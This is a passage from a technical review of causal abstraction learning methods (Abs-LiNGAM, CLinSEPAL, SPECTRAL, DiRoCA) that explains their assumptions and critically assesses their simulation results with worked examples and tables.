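| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 |

Both interventions set Y_1 to 1, but with the weights in the last row they shift Y_2 by different amounts. As in the cholesterol problem, this means no high-level model is consistent with the map.

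The map Y_1 = 2X_1 + X_2 solves this problem. The interventions then set Y_1 to 2 and 1 and shift Y_2 by the same amounts, which fits a high-level weight of 1. But if Y_1 also affected a third high-level variable, the same coefficients would have to work for its effects on both variables. Usually no coefficients work for both when the definitions of the affected variables are already fixed.

Edges inside the affected block also change the condition. If X_3 affected X_4 with weight 0.5, one unit of X_3 would add 1.5 to Y_2, so s_2 would be (1.5, 1). A row (a, b) would then have to satisfy 1.5a + b = 1, and the weights in the first row of the table would no longer work.

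### Abs-LiNGAM

Abs-LiNGAM starts with many low-level samples and a small number of paired ones, all observational. It has six steps:

1. Fit T to the paired samples by least squares, minimising the sum of ‖T'x − y‖².
2. Set entries of T below a small threshold to zero. The remaining entries identify the relevant variables.
3. Apply the map to every low-level sample, which produces a large high-level dataset.
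4. Learn the high-level graph and weights from this dataset with DirectLiNGAM, an existing algorithm for linear models with non-Gaussian noise.
5. Wherever the high-level graph has no directed path from Y_i to Y_j, rule out all low-level paths from relevant variables of Y_i to relevant variables of Y_j.
6. Learn the low-level graph and weights with DirectLiNGAM, subject to these restrictions.

Step 3 makes up for the shortage of high-level data. Fifty paired records might be enough to fit the map but far too few to find a causal graph. After step 3, the high-level dataset is as large as the low-level one.

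Step 5 can shrink the search. Five groups of six relevant variables have 870 ordered pairs, 720 of them between groups. In a graph without loops, a path can run from Y_i to Y_j or from Y_j to Y_i but not both, so step 5 rules out at least 360 of the pairs. It doesn't restrict dropped variables, because the regression doesn't show which blocks they belong to.

The loss in step 1 compares individual states and involves no interventions, unlike the abstraction errors that the gradient-descent and transport methods try to reduce. Abs-LiNGAM therefore assumes interventional consistency without testing it. In the inconsistent version of the four-variable example, least squares would recover Y_1 = X_1 + X_2 and Y_2 = X_3 + X_4 perfectly. DirectLiNGAM would then return a high-level weight, although no weight is correct. With enough non-Gaussian data, a test could detect that the unexplained part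 of Y_2 still depends on Y_1, but Abs-LiNGAM doesn't include such a test.

### Why the noise must be non-Gaussian

A correlation between two variables doesn't show which one is the cause. LiNGAM, the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, makes the direction identifiable from observational data if the noise isn't Gaussian.

Suppose X_2 = X_1 + E, where X_1 and E are independent and each equals 1 or −1 with equal probability. (LiNGAM assumes continuous noise, but two values make the arithmetic easier.) Regressing X_2 on X_1 gives a slope of 1 and leaves E as the residual, which is independent of X_1. Regressing X_1 on X_2 gives a slope of 0.5. The residual is 0 when X_2 is 2 or −2, but 1 or −1 when X_2 is 0. It is uncorrelated with X_2 but depends on it, so this is the wrong causal direction.

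*AdaPS-LiNGAM* (2026) explains the general result with the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. If two weighted sums of independent noise terms are independent of each other, any noise term that appears in both must be Gaussian. When a regression runs in the wrong causal direction, the residual and the regressor share noise terms, so non-Gaussian noise makes them dependent. With Gaussian noise, a residual that is uncorrelated with the regressor is also independent of it, so both directions fit equally well.

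DirectLiNGAM applies this idea repeatedly. It looks for a variable that none of the others cause, removes that variable's effect from the rest, and starts again. In a comparison on simulated chains, *Bayesian ICA for Causal Discovery* (2026) found that DirectLiNGAM recovered the causal order well when its assumptions held, and much better with larger samples.

Fitting the map doesn't require non-Gaussian noise, but learning either graph does. The high-level graph may be harder to learn because its noise terms are weighted sums over whole blocks, and sums of many independent terms tend toward a Gaussian distribution. For example, exponential noise has a skewness of 2, but the sum of ten such terms with equal weights has a skewness of 0.63, and the sum of 100 has a skewness of 0.2. Even for individual variables, *GaussDetect-LiNGAM* (2025) notes that real noise may be non-Gaussian in ways researchers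 cannot reliably detect.

Abs-LiNGAM also assumes that neither graph has loops. *Coarsening Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models with Cycles* (Madaleno, Pereira and Markham, 2026) shows that low-level data alone can determine a loop-free coarse graph even when the low-level graph has loops.

### Simulations

Massidda and colleagues tested Abs-LiNGAM only on simulated data. They drew random high-level graphs with five or ten variables and random linear maps in which at least half of each block was relevant. They then used the weight condition in reverse to generate low-level models that the high-level models abstract exactly. All noise was exponentially distributed.

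The baseline was DirectLiNGAM on the low-level samples without any restrictions. Each run had 15,000 low-level samples. The smallest models had 150 paired samples and the others had 270, which is always more than the number of low-level variables. The averages over 30 runs were:

| Low-level variables | Method | ROC AUC | Precision | Recall | Seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25–50 | Abs-LiNGAM | 0.965 ± 0.066 | 0.957 ± 0.123 | 0.940 ± 0.074 | 42 ± 13 |
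| 25–50 | DirectLiNGAM | 0.977 ± 0.011 | 0.980 ± 0.013 | 0.953 ± 0.026 | 61 ± 12 |
| 50–100 | Abs-LiNGAM | 0.963 ± 0.043 | 0.939 ± 0.119 | 0.926 ± 0.067 | 179 ± 53 |
| 50–100 | DirectLiNGAM | 0.968 ± 0.025 | 0.958 ± 0.020 | 0.930 ± 0.061 | 394 ± 94 |
| 100–150 | Abs-LiNGAM | 0.927 ± 0.070 | 0.919 ± 0.119 | 0.845 ± 0.132 | 748 ± 121 |
| 100–150 | DirectLiNGAM | 0.928 ± 0.061 | 0.925 ± 0.047 | 0.844 ± 0.128 | 1608 ± 212 |

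The accuracy figures are for the low-level graph. Precision is the share of edges the method returns that are correct, and recall is the share of true edges that it finds. ROC AUC is the probability that a true edge gets a higher score than a false one.

Abs-LiNGAM saved about a third of the time on the smallest models and slightly more than half on the larger ones, with nearly the same average accuracy. Its precision varied much more between runs, which suggests a few runs had very low precision. If step 4 misses a real high-level path, step 5 rules out low-level paths that exist, and step 6 cannot restore them.

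To make such mistakes rarer, the researchers repeated step 4 on random subsets of the data and combined the results. On the smallest models, this raised precision to 0.980 ± 0.015, the same average as the baseline. On the largest models, even ten repetitions left precision at 0.918, although the spread fell from 0.119 to 0.090.

They also ran a version that was given the true map and high-level model. It took about as long as Abs-LiNGAM and was at most slightly more accurate. So with this many pairs, errors in the map reduce accuracy very little, and the final search for the low-level graph takes most of the time. Someone who wants only the map and the high-level model could stop after step 4.

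With too few pairs, Abs-LiNGAM ruled out real paths and failed to recover the low-level model. It matched the baseline once there were nearly as many pairs as low-level variables. This threshold follows from the simulation's design, in which the high-level records contain no measurement error, so each pair gives one exact equation for each column of T. With 40 low-level variables, each column has 40 unknown entries, which 40 independent pairs determine. With fewer pairs, infinitely many maps fit perfectly, and most of them give weight to the wrong variables.

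### Noisy high-level records

In an appendix, Massidda and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the high-level records, increasing it step by step. They used five high-level variables, 25 to 50 low-level variables, 20,000 low-level samples and 150 pairs. They describe the results as preliminary.

Noise gives dropped variables small non-zero coefficients, which the threshold may not remove. To address this, the researchers use the theorem that groups cannot overlap and keep only the largest coefficient for each low-level variable, provided it is above the threshold. They also found that it helps to repeat the regression for each high-level variable with only its selected low-level variables.

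The rule of one pair per low-level variable does not hold when the records are noisy. For independent Gaussian predictors with unit variance, the variance of each estimated coefficient is σ²/(n − d − 1), where σ² is the noise variance, n the number of pairs and d the number of low-level variables. With 50 variables, this is σ²/99 for 150 pairs but σ²/4 for 55 pairs, so the typical error is about five times larger with 55 pairs. Correlated predictors increase the error further. The noise adds no further error after the first step, because Abs-LiNGAM builds the large high-level dataset from low-level samples.

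### Where paired samples come from

Massidda and colleagues target systems where sensors record low-level data cheaply but high-level records are scarce. The two battery groups could not have paired their existing data because they had coated different electrodes on different machines. In *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle*, D'Acunto, Zennaro and colleagues (2025) regard unpaired samples as the realistic case and learn linear maps from them.

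Pairs are easiest to obtain when the map is already known, which is also when they are least useful. For example, a researcher with a detailed simulator can compute total energy or average income for every run, but only by using a known map. Pairs contain new information when the high-level value comes from a separate source, such as a doctor's severity score for a patient whose scan provides the low-level data. Such scores contain errors of judgement, may not be linear in the scan, and may reflect things the doctor noticed that the scan doesn't show. The noisy simulations include only the first of these problems.

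The regression also needs more scored scans when the low-level model has more variables. If the variables are a few dozen brain regions, a study could plausibly collect several scored scans per region. If they are 50,000 individual points in the scan, the regression would need at least 50,000 scored scans, unless the researchers added assumptions such as a limit on how many points each score depends on.

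## Linear maps between Gaussian models from unpaired observations

Suppose one team of neuroscientists divides part of the brain into 45 regions and another divides it into 14. The teams have no paired records, causal graphs or experiments, so neither Abs-LiNGAM nor COTA can find the map between their models. D'Acunto and colleagues developed three algorithms for this situation. They need only the covariance matrix of each team's data and a table of which low-level variables may belong to which high-level variable. The table can leave some memberships open, and it is often easy to fill in because a brain region's location determines its lobe.

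The algorithms look for a linear map tau(x) = T'x that turns the low-level distribution into the high-level one. If all variables are Gaussian with mean zero, the covariance matrix describes the whole distribution, so the condition is

```
T' Σ_low T = Σ_high
```

This is interventional consistency for a single intervention, "do nothing". A correct map must satisfy it, but many incorrect maps can too. D'Acunto and colleagues assume that a constructive abstraction exists and point out that interventional consistency is guaranteed only if the learner finds the true abstraction.

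### Embedding and abstracting back

To narrow the search, they introduce the semantic embedding principle. It requires a second function that embeds the high-level distribution in the low-level space, such that abstracting the result returns the original distribution. Abstracting a low-level distribution and then embedding it back may lose information.

The principle alone excludes very little. If the variables take finitely many values, any surjective map satisfies it, because the embedding can pick one low-level state for each high-level state. A linear map satisfies it whenever the columns of T are linearly independent. For example, if Y = X_1 + X_2, one can embed y as (y/2, y/2), whose entries sum to y.

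The real restriction comes from using T itself as the embedding, so that y becomes Ty. Abstracting back then gives T'Ty, which equals y for every y only if

```
T'T = I
```

The columns of T must therefore be perpendicular and have length 1. All matrices of a given size with this property form a Stiefel manifold. The map Y = 0.6X_1 + 0.8X_2 belongs to one, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. D'Acunto and colleagues describe this constraint as a convenient choice. It preserves distances and angles in the high-level space, and a transpose is simpler and numerically more stable than a general inverse.

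The groups in a constructive map don't overlap, so the columns of T are already perpendicular. The Stiefel condition adds only that each column has unit length, which fixes the scale of each high-level variable. This prevents the learner from shrinking the map, but it also excludes sums and means, the most common ways to aggregate data. For four variables, the column for the sum has length 2 and the column for the mean has length 0.5.

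Finding the correct scale requires already knowing the coefficients. For example, a team that knows its variable is a mean of four regions can double it to get the right scale. The algorithms also exclude nonlinear maps. They cannot drop a variable, as the smoking example drops tar, because their definition of a constructive map requires every low-level variable to belong to a group.

### Matching two covariance matrices

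The learner measures the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the high-level distribution to the pushforward. If S = T' Σ_low T is the covariance of the pushforward and h is the number of high-level variables, the divergence is

```
KL = ½ × [ trace(S⁻¹ Σ_high) + ln det S − ln det Σ_high − h ]
```

Only the first two terms in the brackets depend on T, so the algorithms minimise their sum.

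If two independent low-level variables, X_1 and X_2, have variances 1 and 4, and the true map is Y = 0.6X_1 + 0.8X_2, the high-level variance is 0.36 × 1 + 0.64 × 4 = 2.92. Swapping the coefficients gives a variance of 2.08 and a divergence of 0.032. The true map gives a divergence of zero, but so does any map that differs from it only in the signs of the coefficients. Reversing both signs only reverses the direction of Y, but reversing one changes what the map means. For example, if an experimenter sets X_1 to 0 and X_2 to 1, Y is 0.8 under the true map and −0.8 under Y = 0.6X_1 − 0.8X_2.

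The objective isn't convex, because T and −T always have the same divergence, but S has no inverse at their midpoint, T = 0. The algorithms therefore need several starting points.

One can sometimes rule out a suitable map before searching for one. The eigenvalues of a covariance matrix are the variances along its principal axes. No unit-length combination of the low-level variables can have a variance outside the range of the eigenvalues of Σ_low, so every eigenvalue of Σ_high must lie in that range. In the example, the high-level variance must be between 1 and 4. Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee that a map exists, partly because the condition doesn't take the grouping into account.

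The test applies only to maps with the assumed scale. If the second team recorded the sum X_1 + X_2, the variance would be 5, and the test would correctly show that no unit-length map exists, although the sum is a valid linear map. If the team recorded the mean instead, the variance would be 1.25, which passes the test. The learner would then find Y = 0.96X_1 + 0.29X_2, which reproduces that variance with zero divergence, although the true coefficients are both 0.5. Assuming the wrong scale can therefore lead to wrong weights even when the loss is zero.

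### Three algorithms

All three algorithms take prior knowledge as a table B, with one row per low-level variable and one column per high-level variable. An entry of 1 means that the low-level variable may belong to the high-level variable's group. Each row has a single 1 if the grouping is fully known, and a row has several if its variable's group is uncertain.

LinSEPAL-ADMM and LinSEPAL-PG enforce the table only through a penalty added to the divergence, proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients that B rules out. The penalty pushes those coefficients toward zero, but it doesn't affect the choice between two groups that B allows. A variable with an uncertain row can therefore end up in both, so neither algorithm guarantees a constructive map.

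LinSEPAL-ADMM uses the alternating direction method of multipliers, which divides a hard problem between two copies of the unknown and gradually forces them to agree:

1. Adjust T, keeping its columns orthonormal, to lower the divergence and bring its ruled-out coefficients closer to a separate copy of them.
2. Update the copy by shrinking those coefficients toward zero, setting small ones to exactly zero.
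3. Add the remaining disagreement between T and the copy to a running correction, and repeat until both the disagreement and the changes are small.

D'Acunto and colleagues know of no proof that this procedure always converges.

LinSEPAL-PG, a proximal gradient method, works with a single matrix. At each step, it finds a direction tangent to the Stiefel manifold that lowers the penalised objective. Moving in that direction takes the matrix slightly off the manifold, so the algorithm restores its orthonormal columns. It also shortens the step until the objective falls enough. It stops when the divergence is below 0.0001 or after 1,000 steps. Methods of this type have a convergence proof, though they may converge to a local optimum.

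CLinSEPAL makes the grouping a constraint. It writes each coefficient as a product of three numbers: the entry of B, a learned membership between 0 and 1, and a learned weight. It then requires every low-level variable to belong to exactly one group, every group to have at least one member, and the resulting T to have orthonormal columns. In each round it

1. updates the weights, using a simpler convex approximation of the divergence;
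2. updates the memberships in the same way, under the condition that no group is empty;
3. computes the nearest matrices with orthonormal columns and the nearest table with one group per variable;
4. adds the remaining disagreements to running corrections.

CLinSEPAL is the only one of the three whose formulation guarantees a constructive map, because any solution that satisfies all its constraints is constructive by definition. The map can still have the wrong groups or weights. When B is complete, CLinSEPAL learns only the weights, not the memberships.

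### Simulations with a known grouping

D'Acunto and colleagues first gave the algorithms the complete grouping and had them estimate the coefficients. They mapped 12 low-level variables to 2, 4 or 6 high-level ones. With more than six high-level variables, some groups would have only one member, whose coefficient could only be 1 or −1. For each size, they generated 30 true maps, ran every algorithm from 50 starting points per map, and kept the result with the lowest divergence.

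All three algorithms returned constructive maps with the right structure and a low divergence in every setting. B already contained the structure, so the real test is how accurately they learned the coefficients, which depended on the number of high-level variables. With six, the learned coefficients were close to the true ones. With four, they were somewhat further away, and LinSEPAL-PG did worse than the other two. With two, all three algorithms returned coefficients far from the true ones, even though the divergence was low.

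More starting points wouldn't solve this problem, because a map from 12 variables to 2 has ten free coefficients after the unit-length condition, and a two-by-two covariance matrix gives only three equations. With six high-level variables, there are six free coefficients and 21 equations. The map that simplifies the most is therefore the hardest to learn, although it is often the one researchers most want.

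The distance the researchers report is also lenient. It compares the absolute values of the coefficients one by one, because T and −T fit the data equally well. But this ignores every sign error, including those that matter. By this measure, Y = 0.6X_1 − 0.8X_2 would be a perfect recovery of Y = 0.6X_1 + 0.8X_2.

### Forgetting part of the grouping

The researchers tested partial knowledge on a much smaller problem, with four low-level and two high-level variables. They withheld the group membership of one, two or three of the four low-level variables (25, 50 or 75%) and again generated 30 true maps, this time with 30 starting points each. They treated an algorithm as unreliable if fewer than 90% of its maps were constructive.

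| Memberships forgotten | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 25% | All three algorithms did about as well as with full knowledge, with LinSEPAL-PG slightly behind |
| 50% | LinSEPAL-PG fell below the 90% threshold; LinSEPAL-ADMM still did well but returned fewer constructive maps |
| 75% | CLinSEPAL still returned constructive maps with a low divergence, with slightly less accurate coefficients |

CLinSEPAL is clearly the best choice when the grouping is uncertain. However, this problem is small enough to solve without learning the memberships. With three memberships forgotten, there are only seven possible groupings in which neither group is empty, so a researcher could try each one with the simpler version of the algorithm and keep the best. Learning memberships would be an advantage in larger problems, such as the one with 45 brain regions.

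### Brain regions and brain networks

The brain study used recordings from the Human Connectome Project, which scanned healthy adults at rest. The dataset covers 100 people and divides the brain into 89 regions, 44 in each hemisphere plus the vermis, which lies between the two halves of the cerebellum. D'Acunto and colleagues used the data from the first person's left hemisphere and vermis, which gave them 45 low-level variables and a realistic covariance matrix.

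The researchers generated the high-level data themselves rather than getting it from a second team or a second scan. They used a true linear map with orthonormal columns, which they based on an existing classification of the regions, and then checked whether CLinSEPAL could recover it.

In the first scenario, the high-level model had 14 larger regions and the algorithm received the complete grouping. CLinSEPAL recovered the true map. In the second, it had eight functional networks, such as the visual and motor networks. Scientists disagree about which regions belong to which functions, so the researchers made some rows of B uncertain, at three levels:

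- With low uncertainty, CLinSEPAL found the correct groups, and its coefficients were very close to the true ones.
- With medium and high uncertainty, it assigned some regions to the wrong networks, although the researchers consider the results still useful.

With eight networks, small errors in the coefficients are likely even when the groups are right. The map has 37 free coefficients, but the covariance matrix gives only 36 equations.

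The study shows that the algorithm can handle the correlations in a real brain scan, which are less tidy than simulated ones. It doesn't test whether two real brain atlases are related by a linear map of this kind, because the researchers built that relation into the data. Both levels also describe the same brain. If two teams scanned different people, their covariance matrices would differ for reasons unrelated to the atlases, and the learner would adjust the coefficients to fit those differences too.

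### Networks of models

Science often produces more than two models of a system. If ten teams use ten brain atlases, some atlases may be abstractions of others, and nobody may know which. D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa (2025), in *Networks of Causal Abstractions*, call a collection of models linked in this way a causal abstraction network. Each link joins a finer model to a coarser one. T' abstracts the finer model to the coarser one, and T embeds the coarser model in the finer one. The network is consistent if, on every link, embedding and then abstracting changes nothing. They prove that this is equivalent to the semantic embedding principle holding on every link.

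Their example has a fine model with three variables and two coarser models with two variables each:

| Coarse model | First variable | Second variable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | X_2 | 0.83X_1 + 0.56X_3 |
| B | X_1 | 0.29X_2 + 0.96X_3 |

A and B are both abstractions of the fine model, but neither is an abstraction of the other. Even in a consistent network, the distributions usually agree only in the abstracting direction. A set of distributions that also agree in the embedding direction is called a global section. In this network, a global section would require the fine model's states to lie in both the plane that A embeds and the plane that B embeds, and these planes meet in a line. When the researchers repeatedly mixed each model's distribution with those of its neighbours, all three distributions shrank to a line within 100 steps, so full agreement removed most of the detail in this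 network.

In *Learning Consistent Causal Abstraction Networks*, D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa (2026) learn both the links and the maps from one covariance matrix per model. They start with the sum of the divergences over all candidate links. Each map appears in only one term of the sum, unlike value maps that several squares share, so the learner can solve every link separately.

Ten models form 45 pairs. To avoid solving all of them, the learner first applies a stricter version of the eigenvalue test. If the low-level eigenvalues are 1, 2, 3 and 10 and the coarser model has two variables, the smaller high-level eigenvalue must lie between 1 and 3 and the larger between 2 and 10. Eigenvalues of 5 and 6 would pass the simple range test but fail this one.

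The learner also uses the fact that abstractions compose. If a 45-region model maps to a 14-region model, and the 14-region model maps to an 8-region model, multiplying the two matrices gives a valid map from 45 regions to 8. The learner starts with models adjacent in size and skips every pair whose map already follows from the maps it has found.

For each remaining pair, an algorithm called SPECTRAL replaces the divergence with the equation T' Σ_low T = Σ_high. Any T that satisfies this equation has zero divergence, so there is no need to minimise a complicated function to find it. SPECTRAL factors the low-level covariance as AA' and rescales the high-level covariance by a matrix C so that C' Σ_high C = I. Multiplying the equation by C' on the left and C on the right gives

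```
R'R = I,   where R = A'TC
```

The task is now to find two matrices with orthonormal columns, T and R, that are linked by a linear equation. SPECTRAL updates the allowed coefficients of T by solving a linear system, then replaces separate copies of T and R with the nearest orthonormal matrices, and repeats. Every step has an exact formula. The earlier algorithms approximate the same update with an inner loop, and each pass of that loop takes about as much computation as a full SPECTRAL step. The constraints are still nonconvex, so SPECTRAL also needs several starting points, and it requires the complete grouping.

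On the same simulated problems with 12 low-level variables, SPECTRAL was about as accurate as the three earlier algorithms. It had the same difficulty with two high-level variables, because solving the equation faster doesn't reduce the number of solutions.

To test SPECTRAL on whole networks, the researchers generated 30 chains, 30 stars and 30 trees, each made up of ten models with between 2 and 20 variables. They ran SPECTRAL with either 10 or 100 attempts per pair of models, and at most 1,000 steps per attempt. It never reported a link that didn't exist. It missed some real links with 10 attempts, but found nearly all of them with 100.

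The absence of false links is informative only for the star and the tree. In a chain, every model is an abstraction of every finer one, so all 45 links are real and none can be false. SPECTRAL also needs a grouping for every pair it tries, and the 2026 paper doesn't specify which grouping it was given for pairs with no true map.

The data were also unusual because all the distributions formed a global section, so the variables in each group were exact multiples of one another and the finer models added no detail to the coarser ones. This made the search harder, since all 45 pairs passed the eigenvalue test and it saved no work. But it made the coefficients much easier to determine than in the 12-variable simulations. When a group varies along a single direction, only a unit-length column in that direction, or its negative, reproduces the variance of the high-level variable. The network experiment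 therefore tests whether the method can find links, but provides little evidence about how well it learns coefficients from ordinary data.

*Networks of Causal Abstractions* also extends the approach to Gaussian mixtures, which describe data from several subpopulations or brain states. A mixture provides more information about the map because the same map must fit the mean and covariance of every component. The algorithm, MIXTURE-CALSEP, alternates between matching the components at the two levels by optimal transport and improving the map. In simulations with three components, it recovered the coefficients better than in the single-Gaussian case if the correct matching was given. When it also had to learn the matching, it succeeded with four or six high-level variables but made more mistakes with two.

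The same paper applies causal abstraction networks to a five-agent trading system built from real returns on industry portfolios. D'Acunto and colleagues report that their method recovered the network with high precision, but, as in the brain study, they had constructed the true maps themselves and generated the agents' distributions from them. In the 2026 paper, D'Acunto and colleagues acknowledge that real-world applications are still largely lacking and that their assumptions guarantee only the structure of the learned maps. They expect that ensuring the coefficients are also right may require data from interventions.

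## Maps that hold when the noise distributions change

Every learner so far fits its map to data from one environment, meaning one distribution of the noise terms at each level. But the sources of noise, such as patients' diets or the humidity in a battery factory, can change. A map that fits well in one environment can fail in another, even if every mechanism in both models stays the same.

Suppose a low-level model has two variables, a drug dose X_1 and the resulting blood level X_2 = X_1 + E_2. A high-level model represents the same quantities as Y_1 and Y_2 = Y_1 + U_2, so the correct map copies both variables. A wrong map uses the dose twice, with Y_1 = X_1 and Y_2 = X_1. If patients absorb the drug almost identically, E_2 and U_2 might both have a standard deviation of 0.1. Under do(X_1 = 5), the wrong map always gives a blood level of 5, while the high-level model gives values around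 5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The Wasserstein distance is 0.1, which a learner with few samples could easily miss. If the models are then applied to patients with kidney disease and both standard deviations rise to 2, the wrong map's distance also rises to 2, while the correct map still has no error.

### One environment, some environments, all environments

The exact transformations of Rubenstein and colleagues require the two models to be consistent under one noise distribution. Beckers and Halpern define a stricter version, the uniform transformation, which requires every low-level noise distribution to have a matching high-level one. They prove that a transformation is uniform exactly when some function maps each setting of the low-level noise to a setting of the high-level noise so that the models agree for every setting and every listed intervention.

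The correct map passes this test because the translation can copy the noise, but the wrong map also passes because the translation can set U_2 to zero for every patient. The wrong map fails only Beckers and Halpern's further condition that tau be surjective, because no low-level state maps to a patient whose blood level differs from the dose.

In *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras propose a requirement between these two. The modeller chooses a set of environment pairs, one for each level, and the map must be consistent for every pair and every listed intervention. A set that includes the kidney patients at both levels rules out the wrong map.

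The paper describes uniform transformations as requiring consistency for all pairs of low-level and high-level environments, which is stricter than Beckers and Halpern's definition. Almost no map could satisfy this requirement, because if the low-level environment stays fixed and the high-level one changes, the pushforward stays the same but the distribution it must match changes.

A learner that has only data cannot check whether a map satisfies even the weaker definition. Samples from one environment show how the mechanisms behave only for the noise values that occurred, and infinitely many environments contain other values. Someone who knows the mechanisms can sometimes check the definition by algebra, as with the weight condition for linear models.

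Not everyone agrees that an abstraction should be independent of the noise distribution. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) builds causal models directly from probabilities instead of structural equations, and argues that defining a transformation without those probabilities makes no sense in such a framework.

### A worst case over nearby environments

To turn their requirement into a loss, the researchers define the environment-intervention error. It computes the usual discrepancy between the two paths for each environment pair and each intervention, then combines the results over both. The error is zero only if the map is consistent throughout the set, apart from interventions with zero weight. Their learner, DiRoCA, averages over interventions and takes the worst case over environments:

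```
min over T   max over environment pairs in the set   average over i of  D( tau(P_i), Q_i )
```

This is a form of distributionally robust optimisation, which *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) compares to a game against an opponent who picks the worst distribution. It is usually used to counter the optimiser's curse, in which the option with the lowest error on a sample does worse on average on new data, because it was chosen partly for fitting chance features of the sample.

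DiRoCA's set is a pair of Wasserstein balls. The low-level ball contains every noise distribution within distance ε_low of the estimated one, and the high-level ball has its own radius, ε_high. The opponent can move the two distributions independently. When both radii are zero, DiRoCA becomes an ordinary learner for a single environment.

### Recovering the noise

Nobody observes the noise terms, so DiRoCA has to reconstruct them. It assumes that each variable is a function of its direct causes plus noise. For the blood level, E_2 is X_2 − X_1. If the functions are unknown, DiRoCA regresses each variable on its direct causes and treats the residuals as noise. It uses linear regression for linear models and methods such as random forests or neural networks for others.

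This requires both causal graphs and assumes there are no hidden common causes. If kidney function affected both the dose and the blood level, the regression would attribute part of kidney function's effect to the dose, and the residuals would be wrong. DiRoCA also needs a known omega and learns only linear maps. The paper lists both restrictions, along with the need for known graphs, as limitations.

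Errors in the fitted functions also end up in the residuals. The researchers argue that protection against changes in the noise should therefore also protect against moderately wrong mechanisms.

### Two versions of the algorithm

The empirical version makes no assumption about the shape of the noise distribution. The opponent shifts each reconstructed noise sample by some amount, and the root mean square of the shifts at each level cannot exceed that level's radius. The algorithm then works as follows:

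1. Compute the effect of each intervention from the fitted mechanisms and add the same noise samples every time.
2. Take five gradient steps that change T to reduce the squared difference between the mapped low-level samples and the high-level samples.
3. Take two gradient steps that change the shifts to increase this difference. If the shifts exceed the radius, scale them back.
4. Repeat until the loss changes by less than 0.0001.

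Noise shifts pass through the mechanisms in linear models, but for nonlinear models the published objective adds them directly to the final values, so a shift in the noise of smoking would not affect cancer.

The Gaussian version describes the noise by its means and standard deviations, which the opponent changes. The Wasserstein distance then has a formula, but part of it is hard to differentiate. On the opponent's turn, the algorithm replaces that part with a simpler expression that can only make the loss smaller, so the opponent may not find the worst environment.

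The empirical version compares samples row by row, as if row 7 described the same patient at both levels. The stated justification is that the reconstructed noise belongs to the same unit, but the theory assumes that the two environments are independent. If the rows are unrelated, the comparison can favor a wrong map. Let X and Y be independent samples from the same distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The average squared difference between tX and Y is t² + 1, which is 2 for the correct map, t = 1, but 1 for the useless map, t = 0. Interventions counteract this because a map that is too small also gets their average effects wrong.

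### How large the radius should be

The researchers prove a bound on the distance between the estimated and true environments. It assumes that extreme noise values are rare and that the samples at the two levels are independent. With confidence 1 − η at each level, the radius for N samples of d variables is

```
Gaussian:    log(c/η) / √N
empirical:   ( log(c₁/η) / (c₂ N) )^min(1/d, 1/2)      for large enough N
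```

where c, c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on the noise. With 10,000 samples, 95% confidence and all constants equal to 1, the radius is 0.03 in the Gaussian case and 0.26 in the empirical case with six variables. Halving it takes four times as many samples in the first case and 64 times as many in the second. Kuhn and colleagues explain that the slow rate is unavoidable without more assumptions, because no distribution on N points can approach a general one any faster.

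The constants are unknown in practice, so the researchers set them by hand. They used 1 for the linear synthetic problems and raised c₁ to between 10 and 1,000 for the others. Because the constants were chosen this way, the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to the resulting radii.

The bound also covers only estimation error. It gives a radius that should contain the environment the data came from, but the kidney patients could be any distance away. Protecting against a future change requires judging how large that change might be.

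A second theorem limits the damage inside the ball:

```
worst-case error  ≤  average over i of  ( r_high + ‖Z_i‖ + r_low × ‖T‖ )²
```

Each r is the corresponding radius times √N, Z_i is the mismatch under intervention i before any shifts, and ‖T‖ is the largest factor by which the map can stretch a low-level state. Robustness therefore acts partly as a penalty on large coefficients, so the researchers call it an implicit regulariser.

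That penalty can go too far. Suppose both levels record the same standardised quantity for the same units, so the correct map is again t = 1, and "do nothing" is the only intervention. The worst-case root-mean-square error of the map tX, for t between 0 and 1, is

```
(1 − t) + ε_low × t + ε_high
```

With ε_low = 0.5, the correct map is best. With ε_low = 2, the best choice is t = 0, which discards the data. The researchers state that increasing the radius brings the result closer to a uniform abstraction, but in this example t = 1 is already a uniform abstraction, and it is not chosen when the radius is large. The opponent can shift the noise at the two levels in different directions, whereas Beckers and Halpern let the high-level noise follow the low-level noise.

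### Tests with added noise

The synthetic tests use a continuous version of the smoking–tar–cancer chain and a LUCAS model with six low-level and three high-level variables. The baselines are DiRoCA with zero radii, a barycentre method adapted from COTA, and the regression step of Abs-LiNGAM. To simulate a shift, the researchers add independent noise to the test records at both levels, with a standard deviation of 5 for the chain and 10 for LUCAS. The Gaussian version gave these Wasserstein errors:

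| Method | Chain, clean | Chain, noisy | LUCAS, clean | LUCAS, noisy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero radii | 1.25 | 6.74 | 5.45 | 64.73 |
| Barycentres | 2.63 | 8.43 | 5.75 | 55.11 |
| DiRoCA, radii from the bound (0.11) | 2.67 | 11.28 | 5.86 | 61.86 |
| DiRoCA, radii 1 | 2.01 | 4.14 | 6.97 | 48.05 |
| DiRoCA, radii 2 | 1.74 | 2.37 | 5.53 | 25.79 |
| DiRoCA, radii 4 | 1.90 | 2.59 | 6.81 | 22.99 |
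| DiRoCA, radii 8 | 1.90 | 2.59 | 6.81 | 23.00 |

With radii of 2, robustness raised the error on clean data by 39% for the chain and about 1% for LUCAS, but it cut the error on noisy data by at least 60%. The radii from the bound did badly, and on the chain they gave larger errors than zero radii, both with and without noise.

This is odd, because a radius of 0.11 should give nearly the same map as a radius of zero. Radii of 4 and 8 also gave almost identical results, although the larger radius allows much worse environments. Both patterns suggest that the optimisation often stops before it solves the stated problem.

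The empirical version gained less. On the noisy chain, its squared error was 358 with radii of 2, compared with 393 with zero radii. On noisy LUCAS, it was 982 with radii of 4, compared with 1,291 with zero radii. The radii from the bound gave higher errors, 674 on the chain and 2,928 on LUCAS.

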